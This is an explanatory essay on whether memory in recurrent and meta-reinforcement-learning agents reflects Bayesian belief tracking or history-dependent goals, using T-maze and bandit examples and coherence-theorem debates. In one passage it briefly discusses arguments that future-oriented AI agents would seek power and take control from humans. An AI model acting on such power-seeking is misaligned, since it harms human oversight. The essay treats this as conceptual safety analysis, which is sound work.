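# Memory in recurrent and meta-reinforcement-learning agents: belief tracking or history-dependent goals?

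## The question and the concepts it needs

In reinforcement learning, a software agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts it to earn more reward over time. Many such agents have memory, so their choices depend on past observations as well as current ones, and the same agent can act differently in two situations that look identical. There are two broad explanations. The agent may be using the past as evidence about something it cannot currently see, or its goal may itself concern the past, as when someone keeps a promise because they made it.

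Either explanation could explain how an agent behaves in the T-maze, a small task. The agent starts at the entrance of a corridor, where a cue shows either left or right. It then walks through identical cells to a junction and turns one way or the other. A trained agent turns to the cued side. The junction looks the same in every episode, so the agent's choice must depend on memory. In Bakker's (2001) version, described in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, the cue is a "road sign" that indicates the position of a goal the agent cannot see. The correct turn earns a reward of 4, the wrong turn earns a reward of -0.1, and either one ends the episode. Researchers still use the maze to test memory, for instance in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025).

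On one reading, the agent uses the cue only as evidence of where the reward is, and any better evidence would do as well. On the other, the agent's goal is to match its turn to the cue, and the reward happens to lie on that side. As long as the cue is reliable, both agents make the same turns and collect the same rewards. They also need the same amount of memory. With R equally likely cues, an agent that turns according to the cue must carry log₂ R bits through the corridor, as *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) sets out, so two cues require one bit.

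### Acting on a hidden state

An agent's history is the sequence of its observations, actions and rewards so far. Its policy maps this history to its next action, or to probabilities of actions.

The simplest standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule T(s'|s,a) that gives the probability of moving to state s' after action a in state s, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's objective is the return, which is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. An agent in an MDP sees the state and needs no memory, because every MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, as Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022) note in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline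 for Many POMDPs*.

Memory becomes useful when the agent cannot see the whole state. The standard model for that case is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and later work usually refers to the treatment in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). A POMDP adds a set of observations and a rule O(o'|s',a) for the probability of observing o' when action a has led to state s'. The agent receives o' but never s'. The hidden state consists of the facts that affect outcomes but that the agent does not observe. In the T-maze, the full state is the agent's position and the goal's side, and the goal's side is hidden.

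An agent that knows the rules of the POMDP can still work out how probable each state is. This probability distribution over states, given the history, is the belief state b. After each action a and observation o', Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b':

b'(s') ∝ O(o'|s',a) Σ_s T(s'|s,a) b(s)

Here b(s) is the probability the agent gave to state s before the step. The sum over s is the predicted probability of arriving in s', which adds up the chances of getting there from each possible earlier state, weighted by b(s). Multiplying by O(o'|s',a), the probability of observing o' if action a led to s', then corrects the prediction using what the agent observed. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide by the total over all s', which makes the new probabilities sum to one.

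Suppose the cue in the T-maze is right only 80% of the time, and the goal is equally likely to be on either side. The belief before the cue is then 0.5 for each side. The goal does not move, so the prediction step does not change this belief. The cue then shows left, which has probability 0.8 if the goal is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right. Multiplying these by the earlier beliefs gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and dividing each product by their sum, 0.5, gives a new belief of 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. The corridor cells look the same wherever the goal is, so the belief in left is still 0.8 at the junction. With Bakker's rewards, turning left gives an average reward of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 3.18, and turning right gives 0.72.

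A second, independent cue would work in the same way. If it also showed left, the belief in left would rise to about 0.94. If it showed right, the two cues would cancel and the belief would return to 0.5, whichever came first. Different histories that lead to the same belief state, such as "left, then right" and "right, then left", are evidence-matched. An agent that is only trying to find the reward has no reason to treat these two histories differently, but an agent that wants to match the first cue does.

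A summary of the history is a sufficient statistic if it keeps everything the agent needs to act optimally. The belief state is such a statistic. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, state that the best return an agent can expect after a given history and action depends on the history only through the belief computed from it. We can therefore treat the belief as a state that the agent observes, which turns the POMDP into an MDP over beliefs. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) call this the belief-MDP in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. This relies on the POMDP's assumption that the reward for a step depends only on the state and the action. If the reward also depended on the path, a belief about the goal's location would no longer be enough.

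A sufficient statistic is minimal if it contains nothing unneeded. In a maze with many 80% cues, the full list of cues is sufficient but not minimal, because the belief depends only on the number of left cues minus the number of right cues. At the junction, when no more cues can come, the agent needs only the sign of that difference to choose a turn. Bakker similarly points out that agents that learn directly from reward, without building a model of the environment, may come to resolve the hidden state only as far as doing so earns more reward. An agent can therefore behave exactly as a Bayesian would while its memory holds much less than the full belief.

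### Where an agent keeps its past

A recurrent neural network processes its inputs one at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its memory state, from each step to the next. Writing m for the memory state and x for the new input, which includes at least the last action and the latest observation, the update is

m_t = u(m_{t−1}, x_t)

where training sets the function u. The network computes its action, or its estimate of each action's value, from m_t. Most papers call this vector the network's "hidden state", an unlucky name in this setting, since it has nothing to do with the hidden state of the environment. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a widely used recurrent design in which learned gates control what enters the memory, what stays there and what reaches the output.

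Lambrechts and colleagues note that the belief update, like a recurrent network's update, takes an old summary, an action and an observation and returns a new summary. A recurrent network therefore has the right form to carry out Bayesian updating, but it does not have to. The numbers in m_t need not be probabilities, and the same update could instead store the colour of the first cue permanently.

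A transformer, the design behind current language models, instead computes each output from its context, a stored stretch of past inputs. A recurrent network loses the cue for good if its update does not write the cue into the memory state, whereas a transformer can still use the cue at the junction if it remains in the context. Context length is limited, as Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*. Finding the cue in a transformer's context therefore shows nothing about how the agent uses it, and evidence of that has to come from what the network computes from the context.

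### Learning a task through memory

Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, trains an agent on many tasks drawn from a distribution so that it can adapt quickly to a new task. In memory-based meta-RL, the network's weights stay fixed after training, and all later adaptation happens in its memory. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, describe the weights as implementing a learning algorithm that runs in the network's activity.

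The T-maze becomes a meta-RL problem if we remove the cue and have the agent run the maze ten times in a row with the goal always on the same side. There are now two possible tasks, "goal on the left" and "goal on the right", and the agent isn't told which one it faces. On the first run it can only guess. The reward it receives shows which side the goal is on, so it can go straight there on the other nine runs if its memory state carries over from one run to the next. An observer would see the agent learn from experience, although its weights haven't changed.

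Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, put this in the language of POMDPs. The unknown task w is the hidden state. The environment draws it from a distribution p(w) at the start and then holds it fixed, and everything else may be in plain view. The part of the belief state that matters is the probability of each task given the history:

p(w | history) ∝ p(w) ∏ P(r, x' | x, a, w)

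Each factor in the product is the probability, under task w, of the reward r and next situation x' that followed action a in situation x. In the ten-run maze, one reward of 4 after a left turn raises the belief in "goal on the left" from 0.5 to 1. A history has to include rewards because they are evidence about the task. The formula leaves out the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions. The agent never had access to w, so its choices carry no information about the task beyond what the history already contains.

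A policy is Bayes-optimal if it achieves the highest expected return given the prior over tasks and the evidence so far. Training for average reward across tasks favours such policies. If the agent could observe w directly, Humplik and colleagues' basic setting would be an ordinary MDP, and an agent that only maximized reward would not need memory.

### Two kinds of preference

A state-based preference ranks outcomes by the state of the world alone, under a stated description of that state. A history-dependent preference depends on the path taken even when the present and future states are fixed. Take the state of the T-maze to be the agent's position and the goal's side, and consider two episodes that both end with the agent at a goal on the left. The cue showed left in the first episode and right in the second. An agent that wants to be at the goal ranks the two episodes equally, while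 an agent that wants to match the cue prefers the first. The second episode can happen only if the cue is sometimes wrong, as it is when the cue is 80% reliable.

Both kinds of preference are distinct from the reward used in training. Bakker's reward depends on the goal and the turn, so it is state-based under this description, but an agent trained on it could end up with either kind of preference.

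The distinction is familiar from arguments about rational choice. In *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back. The customer is wasting money if they care only about which pizza they end up with, but not if they enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen.

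A commenter on Byrnes's post objects that states contain records. If every event is recorded in a logbook, a preference about the past can be rewritten as a preference about what the logbook will contain. Byrnes accepts that such translations exist but thinks they explain little, since a simple preference about conduct may become an unmanageably complicated one about the final arrangement of atoms. The objection is still a good reason to specify what the state includes. If the cue's colour counts as part of the maze's current state, wanting to match it becomes a state-based preference. Reinforcement learning researchers routinely treat past events as part of the state. For example, Ni and colleagues (2022) class a task as a POMDP when its reward depends on earlier events, which amounts to treating the relevant part of the past as hidden state.

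Some standard measures of memory do not distinguish belief tracking from history-dependent goals. Ni and colleagues (2023) define a task's reward memory length as the smallest number of recent observations needed to predict the expected reward as well as the full history does. They leave the underlying state out of the definition because it is unknown. In the T-maze, this length spans the whole episode, and it would be the same whether the cue mattered because it revealed the goal or because the designer chose to reward matching it.

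The difference matters because much reasoning about advanced AI starts from the claim that capable agents maximise utility. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, defines the utility function on trajectories, that is, on whole histories. The claim is often based on "coherence theorems", which show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility. But expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) observes. If the ranking can be over entire histories, the claim implies almost nothing about behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. The predictions people usually want from the claim, such as that an agent will gather resources or seek power, need a further premise about what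 the agent cares about. Byrnes argues that an agent optimising the state of the world ten years from now would almost certainly seek power, and that one could predict this without knowing which future it preferred. He would not expect this of an agent whose preferences concern only what it is doing at the moment.

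## Why the same behaviour fits both readings

An observer who knows a T-maze agent's entire policy can predict its turn after any history, but can't tell from the policy alone whether the agent is tracking the goal's side or trying to match the cue. Four constructions show why. Each turns one description of an agent into a different one that predicts the same actions.

### A utility function for any policy

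The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the most general construction in 2018. It applies to any policy that picks a definite action after each history. Let U(h,a) equal 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score, so it maximises U. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with a creature that twitches on the ground. The creature counts as a utility maximiser if its utility function assigns value only to the twitch it makes in each situation, where a "situation" is the entire history of the world so far.

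The construction needs a small fix when the agent can make an episode longer. Suppose the T-maze takes ten forward moves and a turn, with no time limit and no discounting. The policy "walk forward, then turn to the cued side" scores 11. An agent that steps back once scores 0 for that step but gains an extra forward move, so it ends with 12 and beats the policy that U was supposed to favour. The fix is to give no further reward in an episode once the agent departs from the policy. An agent that steps back then keeps only the points it earned before that step, and the policy again scores highest.

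A similar result holds for policies that choose at random. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and machine learning researchers infer preferences from choices. A standard model in both fields makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), where Q is the value of taking action a in state s, including its later consequences. Setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, log π(a|s), always makes this model fit perfectly. The value of being in any state is then log Σ_a π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, so later consequences add nothing to an action's value.

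For a belief tracker in a maze with a reliable cue, Shah's U rewards turning left after a left cue and right after a right cue, so it is the utility function of a cue matcher. The observer has to know the policy before writing U down, so U doesn't show that the agent wants to match the cue. An observer who has seen the agent act after only some histories can't use U to predict what it will do after the others.

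### Averaging the reward over beliefs

A more informative construction starts from what a belief tracker expects to earn. Baisero and Amato (2022), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, define a reward on histories by averaging the reward on hidden states:

R(h,a) = Σ_s b(s|h) R(s,a)

Here b(s|h) is the probability that the belief state assigns to state s after history h. They write that, from the agent's perspective, this is the reward function of the decision process. The history then has the same role as the state in an ordinary MDP.

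Replacing one reward with the other doesn't change any policy's expected return. The agent picks its action from the history alone, so given the history, the action gives no further information about the hidden state. Across all the episodes in which the agent has history h and takes action a, the average reward for that step is therefore R(h,a). Adding up the steps gives the same expected return under both rewards.

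In the T-maze with a reliable cue, R(h,a) is 4 for a turn that matches the cue and −0.1 for a turn that doesn't. A designer who only wanted to train an agent to match cues, without placing a goal in the maze, could have chosen the same rewards.

The two kinds of reward differ when the evidence is weaker. Suppose the agent sees two independent cues, each right 80% of the time. The table compares the belief-averaged reward with a reward for matching the first cue.

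| Cues, in order | Belief in left | Belief-averaged: turn left | Belief-averaged: turn right | First-cue: turn left | First-cue: turn right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.94 | 3.76 | 0.14 | 4 | −0.1 |
| left, right | 0.50 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 4 | −0.1 |
| right, left | 0.50 | 1.95 | 1.95 | −0.1 | 4 |
| right, right | 0.06 | 0.14 | 3.76 | −0.1 | 4 |

The belief-averaged reward is the same in the two middle rows because it depends on the history only through the belief. The first-cue reward differs between those rows, so averaging over which side the goal is on could not have produced it. Every belief tracker therefore maximises some reward on histories, but once we fix the hidden state and the reliability of the cues, many rewards on histories do not correspond to any belief tracker.

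R(h,a) only redescribes what a meta-RL agent maximises. The agent must still receive the original rewards as observations, because it learns about its task from them. In the ten-run maze without a cue, it learns where the goal is from its first reward. If the designer actually gave it the average, 1.95, whichever way it turned, it could not learn the goal's location from that reward.

### Putting the past into the state

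Any preference over histories can also be converted into a preference over states, as the logbook objection to Byrnes suggested. Appending each action and observation to the state achieves this, because the final state then contains everything the utility depends on. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use this method in a footnote to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They analyse policies that depend only on the current state, and note that the analysis extends to other policies if the state encodes the whole history.

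The record an agent keeps can be much shorter than its history. A complete record of ten two-valued cues takes ten bits, but an agent whose goal depends only on the first cue needs just one. Reward machines, which researchers use to specify tasks whose rewards depend on the past, keep only the part of the history that the reward depends on.

The translation works only if the agent can't tamper with the record. If the cue's colour is painted on a board at the junction and the agent has a brush, an agent that wants its turn to match the board can turn either way and repaint the board to match. Repainting doesn't help an agent that wants its turn to match the cue it was shown, so the two agents may turn differently.

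### Trading beliefs against rewards

An observer can also change the agent's supposed beliefs and rewards together without changing the predicted behaviour. Suppose the single 80% cue in the maze shows left. A belief tracker gives the left side a probability of 0.8 and, wherever the goal is, values a correct turn at 4 and a wrong one at −0.1. Turning left is therefore worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 3.18, and turning right is worth 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.72. Another agent thinks the cue is uninformative and gives each side a probability of 0.5, but cares more about the goal when it is on the cued side. It values a correct turn at 6.4 and a wrong one at −0.16 if the goal is on the cued side, and at 1.6 and −0.04 if it is on the other. For this agent, turning left is worth 0.5 × 6.4 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 3.18, and turning right is worth 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.72.

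These numbers are the same as the belief tracker's. If we multiply the probability of each hidden state by some factor and divide the rewards in that state by the same factor, every product of probability and reward stays the same. The same behaviour can therefore come from an agent that has learned something from the cue or from one that prefers goals on the cued side.

Such trades between probabilities and utilities can be possible even when an agent's preferences are complete and consistent. In the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, a "Jeffrey-Bolker rotation" changes an agent's probabilities and utilities together without changing any of its preferences. *Policy Alignment* points out that this isn't a problem for a robot trying to help a perfectly rational human, because the robot can do what the human wants without separating the human's probabilities from their utilities.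 But it is a problem for someone who wants to know which of the two explains an agent's behaviour.

Rawat and Rust explain the problem by counting free numbers. A policy results from an agent's rewards, its discount factor and its beliefs about how actions change the state. With ten states and two actions, the policy contains 10 free numbers, while the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind it contain 211.

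Even if the observer knows the beliefs and the discount factor, rewards can differ without any effect on behaviour. One way to produce such rewards is potential-based reward shaping, which replaces r(s,a) with

r(s,a) + β Σ_s' g(s') p(s'|s,a) − g(s)

where β is the discount factor, p(s'|s,a) is the probability of moving to s', and g is any function of the state. Let g be 10 at the junction of the T-maze and 0 elsewhere. The agent now earns an extra 10β for the move that takes it to the junction and pays 10 when it leaves on the next step. After discounting, the two cancel, so the best policy stays the same. But suppose the door to the junction jams. The shaped reward still pays 10β for pushing forward from the last cell, since its formula has the old transition probabilities built in, and an agent with this reward would happily push at the jammed door forever. An agent with the original reward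 has no reason to push at all. Two rewards that no observation of the normal maze could tell apart thus make opposite predictions in a changed one.

Observers can also use changes in the environment to help distinguish the two readings. According to a result that Rawat and Rust cite, watching an agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition rules identifies its reward up to a constant. Changing the penalties can help too. Suppose each turn at the junction carries a penalty of 2, stopping there carries none, and someone shows the agent that the goal is on the uncued side. The belief tracker goes to the goal, for a net gain of 2. The agent that prefers the cued side values this goal at only 1.6, less than the penalty for turning, so it stops.

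Otherwise the observer has to assume something about the agent's beliefs or its rewards. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that an agent's beliefs about how the world changes match the true probabilities, and then solve for its rewards. Sometimes they can do the reverse. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that treats the reward as known, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and infers the servers' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chances.

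The methods in that survey assume that the agent pursues its reward sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They split a policy into a reward and a "planner", a function that maps any reward to a policy and captures all of the agent's rationality and biases. For any reward and any policy, some planner maps that reward to that policy, because a planner can ignore its input and always output the same policy.

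Three of their examples carry over easily to the T-maze agent. It may be indifferent to everything and built to follow the cue. It may get a reward for each move its policy prescribes and always take the action with the highest immediate reward, as in Shah's construction. Or it may get a penalty for each of those moves and always take the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule these out. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any planner and reward that explain a policy also let us compute it, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three odd explanations consists of the policy plus a few instructions, so its complexity is close to the minimum. We can also take any sensible explanation, reverse the sign of the reward, and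 have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, which adds little length. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has a precise account of what makes one reasonable.

Some of this doubt is excessive for a trained agent, because training favours actions that earn reward and is unlikely to produce a network that scores well by always choosing the action its own goal ranks lowest. But ruling out such networks does not identify the goal. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two different rewards can have exactly the same optimal policy. An observer then can't distinguish them, even knowing that the agent acts optimally.

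### Fixing the state in advance

All four constructions let the observer choose the utilities, the state or the beliefs after seeing what the agent does. The natural reply is that claims about an agent's goals have content if we fix these beforehand.

A toy theorem by John Wentworth and David Lorell shows what an agent's choices can imply about its values. The agent acts in a deterministic MDP, sees the full state, and chooses based only on that state and the time. It values only the state at some final time. Suppose that from each of two states the agent could move to either A or B, and that it moves to A from one and to B from the other. If the policy is optimal, the first choice implies that the agent can do at least as well from A as from B, and the second implies the reverse. So the final state the agent reaches from A must be exactly as valuable as the one it reaches from B.

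Each inconsistency of this kind forces two final states to have equal value, and these equalities can link up. If X and Y have equal value, and so do Y and Z, then X and Z do too. By the theorem, if these links connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only for an agent that is indifferent between them all. Otherwise, it is optimal for some agent that prefers some final states to others. For example, an agent might be able to move anywhere at every step but always stay where it is. For any two states X and Y, it passes up Y when it is in X and passes up X when it is in Y, so it can't be acting optimally on any preference about where it ends up.

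The ban on earlier rewards is necessary because, without it, the observer could attach any reward to any step. Shah's construction would then apply again, and every policy would be optimal for some reward function.

A commenter on the theorem gives an example in which an agent enters a building by the front door or the side door and can then go to room A or room B. Suppose it goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door. If only the final room matters, both choices can be optimal only if the rooms are equally valuable. Now let the state include the agent's route, and add 3 to the value of any history in which it went straight ahead. Say that room A is otherwise worth 2 and room B is worth 1, and that A lies straight ahead from the front door and B from the side door. From the front, A is worth 5 and B is worth 1. From the side, A is worth 2 and B is worth 4. The agent's policy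 is now the only optimal one. "Room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" have become different states, so the agent never faces the same choice twice and its choices can't be inconsistent in the theorem's sense.

The T-maze has the same structure, with the cue in place of the door. If the state is only the agent's position, the agent turns left from the junction in some episodes and right in others. The theorem would then imply that the agent is indifferent to where it ends up, which is absurd for an agent that reaches the goal every time. We can remove the inconsistency by adding either the goal's side to the state, which fits a belief tracker, or the cue's colour, which fits a cue matcher. The theorem's conclusion depends on fixing the state in advance, but the theorem doesn't specify which state to fix.

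### Ngo and Byrnes on states and trajectories

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, doubts that any definition of "state" will do what defenders of coherence arguments want. He considers an agent that pays $50 for each leg of a round trip from San Francisco through San Jose and Berkeley. The agent has wasted its money if its preferences are over world-states (snapshots of the universe at one moment), but not necessarily if they are over world-trajectories (complete courses of events). No set of choices is incoherent when preferences are over trajectories.

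No theorem requires an agent to care about snapshots of the world, and Ngo thinks many reasonable goals can't be expressed in terms of them. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment doesn't determine whether they have succeeded, because the records of earlier readings may be lost or false. Ngo also points out that nobody ever returns to quite the same state. A traveller comes home older and with new memories. We usually ignore such differences, but the theorems don't require an agent to do so. Ngo therefore recommends predicting behaviour with Shah's looser, openly subjective notion of goal-directedness instead of formal coherence. He later added a note that he was no longer confident the two definitions were useful, though he still endorsed the post's general argument.

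Byrnes accepts the logical point but draws a different lesson from it. He sees very good reasons to expect powerful future AI systems to act on preferences about the distant future, and he criticises people who think we could build one that never does. But he thinks an agent can have other kinds of preferences too, as humans do. He sketches an AI that rates each plan separately on how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then combines the ratings. The paperclip rating depends on future states, while the control rating also depends on what happens along the way, because a plan that took power away from people and gave it back much later could end in the same state as one that left them in charge throughout.

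If Byrnes is right, which reading is correct may be a matter of degree. A T-maze agent might value reaching the goal at 4 and matching the first cue at 0.5. Given several cues that are each 80% reliable, it would go wherever most of them point, as a pure belief tracker would. The extra 0.5 would affect its choice only when the cues are evenly split.

Some defenders of coherence arguments answer that training would eliminate strange preferences over histories. An agent that paid to travel in circles would get less reward than one that didn't, at least where the reward depends on later outcomes. They are correct in those cases, but they concede Shah's point by adding a premise about how the agent came about. Their answer also doesn't rule out preferences over histories where the training reward itself depends on the past.

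 It also leaves room for preferences over histories wherever the training reward itself depends on the past.

Grace also objects to Shah that behaviour an observer can rationalise may still be incoherent given the agent's actual preferences and beliefs. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership whose extra classes they can't attend. One can invent a utility function that favours this exact sequence. But if the assistant's internal preferences are in fact for a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and it weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards, and it or its makers have a reason to change it. On Grace's view, what an agent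 wants depends partly on its internal mechanisms, so examining them could settle cases that behaviour leaves open.

### What partial observability adds

The toy theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, and its authors say the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state. The T-maze with an 80% cue shows why. Suppose the observer records only the agent's position and the goal's true side. When the goal is on the left, the agent turns left in 80% of episodes and right in the other 20%, though the observer records the same state each time. The theorem's reasoning would imply that the agent doesn't mind missing the goal, but no agent with the same evidence could do better. The agent turned different ways because its beliefs differed, and the observer's description of the state left those beliefs out.

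Baisero and Amato found that the same gap causes problems in training. One of their test environments is a maze of four rooms with a good exit and a bad one, where the colour of a beacon identifies the good exit. An agent that has seen the beacon and an agent that hasn't can stand on the same spot in the same maze and have very different prospects. Some training methods nevertheless give the true state, instead of the agent's history, to a critic, which is a network that estimates future return. Baisero and Amato prove that the value this critic is supposed to learn is generally ill-defined, and that even where it is well-defined, it can be a biased estimate of the agent's prospects. This is because the agent's future actions depend on what it has learned, which the state does not determine.

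Gathering information can look like the circular trip to Berkeley. Suppose the 80% cue is in a side room, and the agent loses 0.5 reward by going to look at it before returning to the corridor. Its position and the goal's side are the same as before, but the agent's expected reward at the junction has risen from 1.95 to 3.18, so the detour is worthwhile if it loses less than 1.23. Ngo argues in a footnote that discussions of coherence must count the agent's memories as part of the state, since otherwise a trip to a bad state and back for information would be incoherent. He mentions the belief-MDP as one way to do this.

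Including the agent's belief in the state is a compromise between recording only its surroundings and recording its whole history. Histories with matching evidence then lead to the same state, so an agent can again be inconsistent. With three 80% cues, "left, right, right" and "right, left, right" both give a belief of 0.8 that the goal is on the right. An agent that matches the first cue turns left after the first sequence but turns right after the second. This makes no sense for an agent that wants the goal and has accurate beliefs about the cues, because in both cases turning left is worth 0.72 and turning right is worth 3.18.

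The requirement of accurate beliefs matters here. Suppose the agent thinks that the first cue is right 95% of the time and the others 80%. After "left, right, right", the first cue favours left by 19 to 1, and the other two together favour right by 16 to 1. The agent's belief in left is therefore 19/35, or about 54%, and it turns left in pursuit of the goal. After any sequence of three cues, it turns the way the first one pointed, exactly as a first-cue matcher would. Assuming rational expectations would exclude this agent, since the first cue is no more reliable than the rest, but that assumption is justified only to the extent that training taught the agent how reliable the cues are.

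## How training for reward produces Bayesian belief updating

Training can teach an agent how reliable its cues are without anyone giving it the probabilities. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 episodes of the T-maze with a single 80% cue, and the goal is on the left in 500 of them. The cue shows left in 400 of those 500 episodes and in 100 of the other 500. So of the 500 episodes in which the agent sees a left cue, 400 have the goal on the left. In these episodes, turning left earns an average reward of 3.18 and turning right earns 0.72, exactly the values that follow from a belief of 0.8 that the goal is on the left. The training algorithm only has to make the actions that earn more reward more likely, so nothing in this process has to apply Bayes' rule.

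Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) show in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that the same holds for distributions of tasks in general. They call the training data "Bayes-filtered" because, among episodes that share a history, each task appears in proportion to its probability given that history (its posterior probability).

### Regrouping the average by history

Meta-RL training aims to maximise the return averaged over tasks:

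J(π) = Σ_w p(w) E[r_1 + … + r_T | w, π]

Here π is the policy, p(w) is the probability of drawing task w, and T is the number of steps. For the agent to meet a particular history h, it must choose the actions in h, and the environment must respond with the observations and rewards in h. The probability of h in task w is therefore a product of two parts:

P(h|w,π) = A(h) L(h|w)

A(h) multiplies together the probabilities with which the policy chose each action, and L(h|w) does the same for the environment's responses. The task doesn't appear in A(h) because the agent can't see it. Bayes' rule lets us rewrite p(w) L(h|w) as Z(h) p(w|h), where Z(h) = Σ_w p(w) L(h|w) is the same for every task. We can then add up the rewards history by history instead of task by task:

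J(π) = Σ_h A(h) Z(h) Σ_a π(a|h) Σ_w p(w|h) r(h,a,w)

where r(h,a,w) is the average reward for taking action a after history h in task w. The innermost sum is again a belief-averaged reward, with the task as the hidden state.

It remains to find the best action after each history, and the easiest place to start is the last step. Nothing comes afterwards, so the best action is the one with the highest innermost sum. At earlier steps, the agent must also count what it can earn later. If h' is the history after the action and the environment's response, the value of acting optimally from h onwards is

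V(h) = max_a Σ_w p(w|h) ( r(h,a,w) + E[V(h')|h,a,w] )

Dynamic programming finds a best action for every history by working backwards to the first step, and together these actions maximise J. We can choose them one at a time because A(h) contains only earlier actions, so what the agent does after h does not affect how often it reaches h.

If each task is an MDP, the history affects V only through the current situation, the posterior and the number of steps left. An optimal agent can forget everything else, as long as it can keep the posterior up to date. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that predicts the tosses of a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. After n heads in t tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (n+1)/(t+2). Ten tosses can produce 1,024 sequences, but the agent needs only 11 memory states after the tenth toss,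 one for each possible number of heads.

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that the meta-reinforcement-learning objective matches that of a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the belief-MDP for an unknown task. Solving a Bayes-adaptive MDP exactly is intractable for all but the simplest problems, so researchers train networks to approximate the solution.

### A two-armed bandit

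The two-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is simple enough to solve by hand. The agent repeatedly chooses one of two arms. Each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability that the agent doesn't know, and otherwise pays 0. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the belief about each arm starts as the distribution Beta(1,1). Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that each win adds one to the first number and each loss adds one to the second. The expected payment from an arm with belief Beta(α,β) is α/(α+β).

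Suppose the agent has pulled arm 1 twice, with one win and one loss, and has two pulls left. Its belief about arm 1 is Beta(2,2), and its belief about arm 2 is still Beta(1,1). Both arms have an expected reward of 0.5, so if only one pull remained, the choice wouldn't matter. With two left, the agent can use the result of the next pull to choose which arm to pull last.

| Next pull | Expected payment now | Best last pull after a win | Best last pull after a loss | Total |
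|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.5 | Arm 1, worth 0.6 | Arm 2, worth 0.5 | 1.05 |
| Arm 2 | 0.5 | Arm 2, worth 0.667 | Arm 1, worth 0.5 | 1.083 |

A win on arm 2 raises its expected reward more than a win on arm 1 would raise arm 1's, because the agent hasn't tried arm 2 and has less evidence about it. A loss on either arm does no harm, since the agent can switch to the other. The agent should therefore explore arm 2, even without a bonus for exploring.

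"Win, then loss" and "loss, then win" both lead to Beta(2,2), so these histories are evidence-matched and the calculation is the same for both. An agent that tended to stay with an arm that had just won would treat them differently. After "loss, then win" it would pull arm 1 again, lowering its expected reward by about 0.033, so training for reward would discourage this habit only weakly.

The same backward calculation also works for longer problems. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) shows that it can handle much larger cases than people commonly believe.

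### RL² and the state-estimator reading

Two papers from 2016 applied this kind of training to recurrent networks, and the method is now called RL². In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) divide training into trials, each consisting of several episodes of the same task. At every step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its memory state carries over between episodes but resets at the start of each trial. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights to increase the total reward per trial. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, this implicitly encourages early exploration, because what the network finds can raise its reward in later episodes.

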